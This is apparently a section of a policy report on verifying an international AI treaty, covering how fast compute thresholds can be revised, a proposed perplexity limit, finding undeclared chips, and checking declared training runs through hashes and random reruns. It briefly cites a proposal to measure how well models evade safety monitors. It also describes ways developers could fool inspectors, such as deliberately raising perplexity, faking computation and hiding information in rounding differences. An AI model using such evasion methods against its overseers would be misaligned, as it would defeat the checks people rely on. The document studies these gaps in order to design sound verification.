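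The Chemical Weapons Convention has lists of chemicals, called schedules, that members must declare and open to inspection. Members can change the lists without amending the treaty. The executive council has 90 days to make a recommendation on a proposed change. The recommendation stands unless a member objects within another 90 days, in which case the matter goes to the full conference. In March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok nerve agent. Soviet chemists had developed this type of agent decades earlier, but it was not on the lists. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding such agents that October, and Russia made a rival proposal. The conference adopted a version of each in November 2019, and the changes took effect in June 2020. They were the first changes to the lists since the convention came into force in 1997.

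The gap in the lists mattered less than it might have, because the convention also bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, listed or not. The Salisbury attack therefore broke the rules even though inspectors had no routine duty to look for the substance. An AI treaty could copy this structure, with a fixed, broad prohibition and a threshold that determines only who must report and accept inspection. This would stop a developer from claiming that a dangerous run was legal because it was small, but it would not help inspectors find the run.

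Changes to inspection methods took the longest. After Iraq's secret nuclear programme was discovered in 1991, the IAEA's board made some improvements fairly quickly under its existing powers. In 1992 it asked states to report new nuclear facilities as soon as they decided to build them, instead of following the previous norm of 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Giving inspectors wider access required new legal authority, and the board didn't approve the model agreement for this, the Additional Protocol, until May 1997. Each state then had to accept its own version. The United States signed in 1998 and brought its version into force in 2009.

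The last column of this table shows how far a compute threshold would drift during each delay, assuming the slow rate of a threefold fall per year.

| Change | What changed | Period | Time | Threshold too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | Numbers in an existing rule | Agreement in June 1990 to effect in March 1991 | 8 months | 2 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention schedules | What the inspections cover | Proposal in October 2018 to effect in June 2020 | 20 months | 6 |
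| Montreal Protocol amendment | What the limits cover | Agreement in June 1990 to effect in August 1992 | 25 months | 10 |
| IAEA Additional Protocol | How inspectors check | Discovery in mid-1991 to a model text in May 1997 | 70 months | About 600 |

The periods start at different points, which makes the Montreal Protocol look faster than it is. Members must circulate a proposed adjustment six months before they vote, so the full process takes at least about a year. The 1990 adjustment took at least 14 months from proposal to effect. After that long, a compute threshold would be nearly four times too high.

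The adjustment was fast because members had consented in advance to a narrow kind of change and set a deadline for it to take effect. If consensus fails, they can decide by a two-thirds majority that includes most developing and most developed members. In practice they have agreed by consensus, but the possibility of a vote makes stalling less effective. The Wassenaar Arrangement needs consensus for every decision, and Wasil and colleagues report that other members have accused Russia of blocking updates to the list of controlled exports. The IAEA's early reforms also went faster because the agency already had the authority it needed.

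The procedure's design only partly explains how quickly governments acted on CFCs. By 1990 scientists had linked CFCs to the hole in the ozone layer, and manufacturers were developing substitutes. Nobody has a substitute for training large AI models, and the evidence about their dangers is far less settled. Governments that copied the procedure exactly for AI might still decide more slowly.

### Whether to limit a model's perplexity

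A rule that stays current for longer would need less revision. In November 2026 OpenAI put forward a candidate, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If *q*₁ to *q*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the *n* tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln *q*₁ + … + ln *q*ₙ) / *n*)

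A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. A model's loss is the natural logarithm of its perplexity, about 0.69 in this case, and a lower loss is better. Developers measure loss at the end of pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, dated 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) sees modern AI mainly as harnessing the intelligence that comes from training ever better predictors, and so treats progress in prediction as the thing to track. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Under the proposal, developers would agree on a limit and not cross it until they could understand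 and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone.

On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman turned this into a broader proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but passing each one would require evidence of adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company called perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". OpenAI named no first limit, no body to check compliance and no consequence for a developer that broke the rule.

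A rule based on perplexity is attractive because developers can't get round it by making pretraining more efficient. A model that reaches a loss of 0.70 with a tenth of the compute still has a loss of 0.70. A staff member at METR, which evaluates AI models, made this point in a personal capacity in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). The staff member considered perplexity a much better basis than compute alone, because a large part of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

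Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December. Kaplan praised OpenAI's openness, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool. The trouble with it as a limit is that it ignores reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures that Kaplan used against the proposal, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index:

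| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, scores rose from 130 to 140 across three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with nearly identical losses. Low loss therefore indicates at least a certain level of ability, but a model with high loss may still be capable.

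Kaplan also objected that a limit might encourage developers to pretrain smaller models and then apply heavier reinforcement learning, which could make the models less safe. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that developers could also use the waiting time to find better ways of training.

A cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of AI progress, if a result from open models also holds for the leading closed ones. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared openly released reasoning models with the same underlying perplexity. Their capability scores still rose 52 per cent as fast as those of the best open models, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. Ivanov considers it far from certain that the result transfers to closed models, since developers under a cap would put all their effort into methods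 the cap doesn't restrict.

Perplexity limits could also require quick decisions. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models and found that log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. A developer would take 11 months to cross the window from 0.70 to 0.68 at the old rate and about seven weeks at the new one. The measurement is fairly fragile because it relies on one small set of text from OpenAI's own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the measurement method produced the curve's shape. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase describes this explanation as possible but doubtful.

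Comparing developers is harder still. Davidmanheim explains that Anthropic's models break text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which makes each token easier to predict, so without an adjustment they would look closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI employees answered that adjusting for this isn't hard. They are probably right, because dividing by characters instead of tokens would remove most of the distortion. Developers also test on different text, but a common test would tempt developers under a limit to make their models look worse than they are. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying in the same discussion, thought it easy to raise perplexity while barely harming the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberate sabotage on a known set of text would be simple, but thought most other plausible measures easier to game.

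Perplexity has a mathematical limitation too. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that if a compact model of the standard type predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence that it gets wrong despite a very low perplexity. Perplexity can also favour a more confident model over a more accurate one. These results show little about how well perplexity tracks ability in practice, but they are a reason not to base a treaty on one score.

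According to Faisal, Kaplan would replace the single limit with measures of how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade the monitors meant to catch unsafe behaviour, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors based inside the companies would check the figures. These measures are closer to what governments worry about, but they require deeper access. Inspectors can estimate compute from chips and electricity without seeing a model, but they need access to the model to measure its perplexity or test its abilities.

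The evidence so far suggests that perplexity would be a poor replacement for compute in a treaty between rivals, but useful for setting the compute threshold. If developers reported the compute, loss and capability score of each declared model, the parties could calculate *d* from recent data and reset the threshold accordingly. Inspectors would still look for chips, but the limit they enforced would be based partly on what current models can do.

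### Objections to rules that can change

A company that has spent a year preparing a training run wants to know that the run will still be legal when it starts. If the parties can change the threshold at any meeting, they can outlaw an investment worth billions. Notice periods and exemptions for runs already under way would reduce this risk, but they would also delay the effect of a new threshold. By the formula, the compute needed for a given capability falls during six months' notice by a factor of 1.7 at the slow rate and almost 8 at the fast one.

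Governments may also change rules for reasons unrelated to risk. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office in January 2025, which ended the 10²⁶ reporting threshold. Within a treaty, a state in the lead might press for a threshold just below the size of run its rival needs to catch up, while a government close to its AI companies might press for a looser one. Voting rules can restrain this, and so can limits on the size of each change. If the parties could lower the threshold by no more than a factor of four a year, they could keep pace with any *d* of six months or longer. That covers the slow estimate of 7.6 months, but the threshold would fall far behind if *d* were two months. A tighter limit would protect better against abuse but make it harder to keep up with AI progress.

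The most serious worry is that states won't sign a treaty that others can change later. The Montreal Protocol is encouraging, since nearly every country belongs to it even though adjustments bind members without their ratification. But it offers poorer members money, restricts trade with outsiders, and deals with refrigerants and spray cans, where the United States and China have far less at stake than in AI. In the START treaties, the closest precedent between nuclear rivals, each side kept a veto, and the United States and China would probably each insist on one in an AI treaty.

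A veto would make frequent renegotiation unreliable, so the parties might do better to agree on a schedule when they sign. They could write the formula into the treaty and let the threshold fall automatically. Companies could then calculate the limit for any future month, which would also address much of the complaint about legal certainty. The danger is choosing the wrong *d*. If the treaty assumes a threefold fall a year and the true figure is sixtyfold, the threshold will be 20 times too high after 12 months. If progress slows, the treaty will soon cover many harmless models. A threshold that keeps falling will also eventually reach facilities too small for inspectors to detect. Regular reviews, perhaps every six months, would let the parties correct the rate using recent measurements.

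An expiry clause can reassure a state that its commitments are not permanent. New START had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years, so it would end by 2026 whether or not a successor was ready. A treaty on AI would need a much shorter term, and its designers would have to decide what happens when a review ends in deadlock. If the limits lapse, a government that wants to race only has to stall. If the threshold keeps falling on schedule until both sides agree otherwise, stalling gains that government nothing, but a government that expects deadlock will be more reluctant to sign. A middle course is to freeze the threshold at its last value for a fixed period, say six months, before the treaty expires. At the slow rate, the frozen threshold would be off by less than a factor of two by the end of that period, and both governments would have time to reach an agreement.

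## Finding computing capacity that was never declared

Inspectors can apply even an up-to-date compute threshold only to chips they know about. Suppose a state declares 40 data centres and inspectors check every computation in them without error. They would know that the declaration is correct but not whether it is complete, because an undeclared 41st data centre could be training a forbidden model.

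Nuclear inspectors make the same distinction. A declaration is correct if everything in it is accurate, and complete if it leaves nothing out. The inspectors who missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme were checking mainly for correctness.

Completeness is missing from the usual list of four requirements, although all four depend on it. Blocking forbidden runs on monitored chips, or lowering the threshold, does nothing about a run on unmonitored chips. A chip that proves compliance without revealing secrets is useful only where someone has installed it. States that share control of the regime control only the compute it covers. Completeness also differs from anticipation, although it could perhaps count as part of it, since anticipation includes early detection. Anticipation is about how soon inspectors find a violation, and a deadline helps them little if they don't know which building to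 visit.

### Why hidden chips are the hardest part

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that wherever there are enough chips to break an agreement, those chips must be under control. They divide the work into three tasks:

- **Preventing escape:** making sure that monitored facilities keep to the rules.
- **Preventing uncontrolled acquisition:** making sure that newly made chips go only to monitored facilities.
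- **Detecting hidden capacity:** finding existing chips that nobody has declared.

They then consider how each task changes as the compute needed for a violation falls. Monitoring known facilities remains fairly effective, because inspectors watch each chip and can have the power cut off as a last resort. Controlling new chips also remains effective, because so few companies can make them. TSMC dominates fabrication and advanced packaging, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. Both tasks get more expensive as more people become able to break the agreement, but neither has a cluster size below which it stops working.

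Detecting hidden computing capacity stops working once facilities are small enough. A smaller facility has a weaker physical signature and fewer employees who might talk, and more ordinary buildings resemble it. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect detection to fail first.

Their confidence about the other tasks covers only technical feasibility. They do not consider consumer graphics cards or objections based on sovereignty or cost. They found that existing proposals concentrate on monitored facilities. Two of the eight they compared, one by Al Ramiah and colleagues and one by Anthony Aguirre, include no method for finding hidden capacity.

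Inspectors will have to keep searching for hidden chips after the agreement begins unless control of new chips is perfect, which nobody has come close to achieving. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite US export controls. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.) The 90 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mostly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed.

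A treaty might curb chip smuggling better than export controls do. Selling the banned chips is legal inside China, but under a treaty both governments would have promised to stop such sales. A government that intended to cheat could still help the smugglers.

### How much of the world's compute anyone can locate

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. They report that Epoch AI had located the facilities holding 15 per cent of them and traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belonged to Chinese owners and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. That is the approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

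The 15 per cent figure is out of date. It comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, published in November 2025, when the database covered 13 large American sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives 46 per cent of global AI compute for 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. The earlier figure was low mainly because the project had just begun and covered only large sites.

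The remaining compute will probably be harder to find. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the database covered 44 per cent of compute in September with 86 sites. Adding ten more sites by late November raised coverage by only about two percentage points, although the world's total compute was also growing.

Tracing owners is easier because a few companies own most of the chips. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025. These companies announce their purchases to investors and have little reason to hide them, so the high proportion of traced chips is weak evidence of how easily inspectors could trace chips bought in secret.

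Knowing who owns chips also doesn't reveal where they are. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* is based largely on sales, and its figures for China leave out smuggled chips. In one case from the smuggling study, a Singaporean cloud company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, all with a known owner, but Nvidia's own survey of the company's sites found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000.

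Accounting for chips cannot by itself rule out undeclared computing capacity. Inspectors could rule out a single hidden cluster of 10,000 chips by subtracting declared chips from the world total only if they knew that total to within 0.05 per cent. With an error of 5 per cent, they could miss 100 such clusters.

### What satellites can see, and what that means for a threshold

Satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts (MW), enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s. The figure comes from Joshua Clymer, who tested an image classifier on known facilities. The classifier recognised all those above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

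Cooling equipment is the main clue to undeclared computing capacity. A cluster of 10,000 H100s needs a cooling plant that looks out of place on the small building that houses it. A cluster of 1,000 can use the kind of equipment found on hospitals and hotels, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. Deliberate concealment makes clusters of every size harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten think that, with such concealment, nobody could fully rule out hidden facilities of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

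Whether a limit of 10,000 chips is good enough depends on the threshold. An H100 can perform 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at the 8-bit precision that Epoch AI believes most leading training runs use. If training achieves 40 per cent of that speed, which is an assumption, *N* chips need the following number of days to perform *C* operations:

days = *C* / (*N* × 0.4 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400)

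Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a ban on training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. A cluster at the satellite limit could exceed this threshold in 15 days, and one a tenth of that size could do so in about five months. The table below gives the results for this ban in the middle column, between those for a stricter and a looser ban.

| Hidden cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
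|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 35 hours | 15 days | 146 days |
| 1,000 H100s | 15 days | 146 days | 4 years |
| 100 H100s | 146 days | 4 years | 40 years |

Satellites are therefore not enough to verify a ban on training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. They come closer at 10²⁶, where a cluster too small to see would need at least five months to complete a run, but the compute needed for a given ability falls every year. A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025) would monitor clusters of more than 16 H100s. That threshold is 625 times smaller than the smallest cluster satellites can detect, so enforcement would depend almost entirely on declarations, chip tracking and informants.

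The satellite limit also applies to power rather than computing capacity, and chips are becoming more efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an improvement in performance per watt of about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, a 10 MW site that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents today could hold about 26,000 in two years.

The amount of compute that fits below the satellite limit also depends on the kind of chip. Colossus 2, the SpaceXAI site in Memphis, has 1.11 million H100-equivalents on 946 MW, or about 11,800 per 10 MW. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 on 170 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), or about 4,800 per 10 MW. China could therefore fit more than twice as much compute below the limit with smuggled American chips as with its own.

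### Methods that need more or less cooperation

Inspectors have other methods besides satellites. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods and sorts them by the access they require.

Five methods of finding undeclared computing capacity need little or no help from the suspected state: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Epoch AI's database shows how much outsiders can learn from remote sensing and some public documents. Its researchers look for cooling equipment, backup generators and an electrical substation. After a newspaper reported that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They can also estimate a site's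 power from its cooling. At a Google building in Omaha, the size and number of the fans implied 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the capacity given in a permit.

Finding a data centre is harder than recognising one, however. The search in Mississippi began with a news report, and many others begin with company announcements. Epoch AI warns that it may be missing many sites below 100 MW, although Clymer's classifier began to fail only at 10 MW. A secret programme would not announce its sites, so an agency searching a whole country would have to examine far more images with far fewer leads.

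Electricity records could narrow the search, because data centres draw a steady load day and night. Cryptocurrency mines have a similar load pattern, so analysts would need to tell the two apart; US officials have identified 137 such mines. Estimates of the number of data centres above 10 MW worldwide range from 335 to 1,325, few enough for analysts to check individually. Smaller clusters would be harder to find this way, because 100 H100s draw about 0.1 MW and millions of ordinary businesses each draw about as much.

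Comparing countries' customs data can reveal discrepancies without site visits. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is consistent with other evidence of smuggling, but does not show where the servers went.

Informants can reveal computing capacity that no instrument would detect. Wasil and Reed's group cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who exposed misconduct at Merrill Lynch shared $83 million after the company settled for $415 million. Someone reporting a secret state programme would face much greater danger, and would need a safe way out of the country as well as a reward.

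Inspections and interviews require the state's consent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes visits to suspected sites, guided by satellite images and suppliers' records. Inspectors could also compare buildings with their plans to check for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear facilities. Regular interviews with staff would help because an employee with something to report would not have to seek out an inspector.

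The remaining methods rely on the chips. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory through packaging to its data centre, and then check that it stays there. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, assess several such checks that could be ready within about a year:

| Check | Likely effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Low |
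| Video inspection | Medium | Moderate |
| Visiting the site | High | High |
| Asking for randomly chosen chips back at short notice | High | Moderate |
| Measuring how fast a chip answers a trusted server | High | Low |

The last check works because no signal travels faster than light. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server receives a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds of sending a request, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres. Avellar and Grunewald suggest running this check continuously and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. The check reveals little about chips in transit or storage, and it cannot locate a chip that does not take part.

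Inspectors can be misled even when they visit a site. US prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro deceived inspectors about equipment that had already gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to confirm that the machines on site work.

### How the IAEA compares its sources

The IAEA deals with unreliable evidence by comparing sources. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes three streams of information: what a state reports, what the agency collects through its own inspections, and everything else, including news, satellite images and tips from other states. Analysts compare them roughly once a year for each country. If a state reports no new facility but a trade journal describes a large order of specialised equipment, the analysts can ask about that order.

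A similar method could work for chips. Verifiers could compare a state's declared inventory with manufacturers' sales records and inspectors' counts, and then with the electricity its data centres use. Annual reviews would be too slow for some purposes, though, because a 10,000-chip cluster could take only 15 days to break a ban on training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP.

Krawec looked for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA tools and discussed three in detail. A public database of open-source information is the most feasible, because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. The IAEA's database gathers new material twice a day and tags it by country and facility. Each analyst spends between five minutes and an hour a day checking the entries. Voluntary reporting by developers is moderately feasible, because it depends on their goodwill. Compulsory hardware inventories are the least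 feasible for now, because no international body has the power to demand them.

Parts of the database already exist. Besides Epoch AI's work, *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) provides data on 775 data centres outside the United States. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that public listings vary in accuracy and completeness, and recommends satellite images as an independent check.

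Collecting published information is the most feasible tool, but also the weakest against a government that is hiding something, since it finds only what people have chosen or been careless enough to publish. It would still be worth building, because once analysts have recorded the ordinary data centres, they can spend their time on the buildings they cannot explain. Compulsory chip inventories would add much more, since any undeclared chip would then be a violation, whatever the state was using it for.

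### Whether anyone can prove a negative

Sceptics can reply that no amount of searching proves there is nothing left to find. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) shows how this problem affected negotiations on a nuclear test ban. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit the sites of some doubtful events. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, not the results of technical calculations. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

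Daley expects the same dispute over AI. Opponents of an agreement can always describe another way to cheat and demand closer inspection, which the other side will resist as spying. The National Institute for Public Policy makes the more basic objection that the arms-control method of counting and capping was never designed for a general-purpose technology. That objection is strong against rules on how chips are used, but much weaker against a cap on the amount of computing.

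A regime can deter cheating without proving that none exists, which is the best answer to the sceptics. The forum post *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* uses an idea from cryptography, the covert adversary, which will cheat only if it expects to stay hidden. Such an adversary has to escape every method of detection, since any one of them could expose it. It is deterred when the probability of being caught, multiplied by the resulting loss, exceeds the gain from cheating.

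Suppose five independent methods each have a 30 per cent chance of exposing a hidden cluster. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. A penalty 1.2 times the gain from cheating would then deter it, compared with 3.3 times for one method alone. If the cluster is smaller and each method's chance drops to 10 per cent, the combined chance is 41 per cent and the penalty has to be 2.4 times the gain.

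These percentages are invented, and real methods are not fully independent. Satellites and electricity records are both less likely to reveal a smaller site, which also has fewer staff who might inform on it. The calculation also assumes that the cheat fears the penalty, which may not be true of a government that expects a decisive lead. Still, several mediocre methods together can pose a serious risk to a cheat, particularly at large sites.

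Daley accepts that "We will not prove the negative" and asks only that inspectors be able to detect cheating that matters in time for others to respond. The parties to the 1963 treaty in effect banned the tests they could verify without inspections. An AI agreement could likewise begin with a threshold at which detection works reasonably well, perhaps near 10²⁶ FLOP today, and lower it only as chip tracking improves. But dangerous abilities may need less compute than that.

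Daley also recommends joint technical exercises before governments settle their negotiating positions. Scientists working on the nuclear test ban spent two decades testing detection methods together. That would be far too slow for AI, so Daley proposes short, repeated rounds. If searchers in these exercises had to find data centres of different sizes without knowing their locations, negotiators could use measured detection rates.

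## Checking an AI developer's work without learning its secrets

Even when inspectors know where all of a state's chips are, they still need to find out what the chips are doing, and developers have good reasons to keep that secret. Privacy here means that a state or company can show it is following the rules without revealing its secrets to inspectors.

| Secret | From whom | Why it is sensitive |
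|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Rival states and companies | Whoever copies them has the finished model |
| Training methods | Rival developers and the states behind them | A short description may be enough to reproduce an advance |
| Training data | Rival developers | It is expensive to collect and hints at what the developer is planning |
| Customers' prompts and files | Every government, including the developer's own | Customers are not parties to the treaty |
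| Military and intelligence work | Rival states | Even the location of the chips can help an enemy |
| The inspectors' tests | The developer | A developer that knows the tests can train a model to pass them |

A regime can protect these secrets by not collecting them, by limiting who sees them, or by having a computer process them and release only the answer. Inspectors who measure a building's electricity use would learn almost nothing secret, but also little about what the chips are for. A few inspectors allowed to read the code would learn a great deal, but they would still know the secrets after the inspection. Most proposals for AI therefore rely on the third method, although arms inspectors have more experience with the first two.

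### What chemical and biological inspections can teach

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand an inspection of almost any site in another member's territory at short notice. To make this tolerable, the treaty gives the inspected state a right to managed access, which lets it negotiate what inspectors see once they are inside. The state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and ask inspectors to choose a number of buildings at random rather than enter all of them. In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to part of the site. It may also restrict the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals on the treaty's lists, so that the test does not identify a company's secret ingredient. A state that withholds access must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern another way.

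Nobody knows how well managed access would work in a real dispute. Inspectors have made thousands of routine visits to declared chemical plants, but no member requested a short-notice challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years.

Negotiators worked on a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention from 1995 until July 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the draft would put national security and confidential business information at risk and would not make the ban easier to verify. The draft included provisions for managed access, but they did not change the American position.

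Biology is harder than chemistry to inspect without exposing trade secrets. An instrument can test for a listed nerve agent and reveal nothing except whether it is present. But a laboratory may have a legitimate reason to keep a dangerous microbe, such as making a vaccine, so inspectors have to ask what the work is for, and the answer is often a trade secret. AI resembles biology in this respect, because whether a training run is legal may depend on its code, its data and the resulting model, which the developer most wants to keep secret.

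AI inspectors have one advantage over inspectors of fermentation plants, where nobody can reproduce a past batch exactly. With the right files, a computer can repeat an hour of last year's training, and inspectors can compare the results.

### How inspectors could check a declared training run

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of methods for regulation and treaties, describes how the researcher Yonadav Shavit applied this idea to AI rules. In Shavit's version the chips' own firmware periodically saves and hashes the weights. Later proposals add independent equipment on the network. Together they suggest a procedure like this:

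1. The developer declares the run and calculates a cryptographic hash of its code, data and settings. A hash is a short string computed from a file. The same file always gives the same string, but nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the file or find another file that matches it. The inspectors get the hashes and the developer keeps the files.
2. During training, the developer regularly saves a snapshot of the weights and hashes it together with the data used since the last one. Each hash is a commitment, because the developer cannot later swap in a different file without the inspectors noticing.
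3. Devices on the network cables hash the data that passes through them. This gives the inspectors a record that the developer did not write.
4. The inspectors pick some segments of the run at random, and the developer sends the files for those segments, encrypted, to a data centre that both sides trust.
5. Computers there confirm that the files match the hashes. They rerun each segment from its opening snapshot, compare the result with the closing snapshot, and test whether the work obeyed the treaty.
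6. The data centre reports a pass or a fail and deletes the files.

The developer has to commit to its records before anyone chooses which segments to check. A developer that knew the sample in advance could prepare honest records for those segments and invent the rest.

Keeping such records slows training down. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) cites a system for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, that commits to intermediate results and reruns a sample in protected hardware. The system added 11 to 36 per cent overhead to training. For a model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), it stored 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples. At that rate, a million examples would take roughly 90 to 150 terabytes.

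A less compute-intensive method records a compact fingerprint of the weights after every training step and replays a few randomly chosen steps. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, tested it on models with up to 2 billion parameters, where it made training at most 19 per cent slower and used at most 11 per cent more memory. They designed it so that researchers could trust each other's published results. Its practical version relies on a disguised program on the trainer's own machine, and they assume the trainer cannot alter or imitate that program, which may be reasonable for academic researchers but not for an intelligence agency.

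### How many reruns inspectors need

Suppose that a fraction *f* of the records is false, that the inspectors rerun *n* records chosen at random, and that a rerun always exposes a false one. Each rerun misses the fraud with probability 1 − *f*, so the chance of catching it at least once is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1 per cent of the records are false, 300 reruns have a 95 per cent chance of finding one. Smaller frauds need larger samples:

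| Share of records that are false | Reruns for a 95% chance | Reruns for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The formula does not depend on the total number of records, so inspectors can check a huge training run by repeating a small fraction of it. If the run has 100,000 segments, 300 of them are only 0.3 per cent of the work. Checking a run that used 10,000 chips would take the equivalent of 30 chips for the same length of time. The actual figure would probably be higher, since the trusted data centre may have to copy the original arrangement of chips to get an identical result.

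The number of reruns inspectors need depends on how small a fraud could still break the treaty. A site with 100,000 H100s, running at 40 per cent of their full 8-bit speed, performs about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations a year. It could exceed a limit of 10²⁵ operations with 0.4 per cent of that. If the developer disguised the forbidden run with false records, inspectors would need 748 reruns a year to have a 95 per cent chance of catching it. If a rerun detected a false record only half the time, they would need about twice as many.

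A developer might instead leave the forbidden run out of the records, so that every record the inspectors rerun would be genuine. To catch this, the inspectors have to add up the declared work and check whether it accounts for everything the chips could have done. Such estimates are much less precise than a rerun. A 5 per cent error in the estimate of the site's total work could hide about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, 12 times the limit.

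The developer could also fill the records with work that appears to need more computation than it does. Xia and colleagues describe an attack that sets the weights of a large model so that its calculations reduce to those of a much smaller one. The outputs are correct and pass a check, but the chips recorded as busy are partly free for other work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists how to test for code and data designed to fool a rerun among the unsolved problems.

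### Whether a rerun gives the same answer

Genuine records have to pass the check, or inspectors will face too many false alarms. Even if a genuine record fails its rerun only once in a thousand times, a sample of 3,200 records has a 96 per cent chance of producing at least one false accusation.

AI chips make this difficult because they round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the chip handles at once. Inspectors could accept results that are nearly right, but a cheat could then hide information in the differences.

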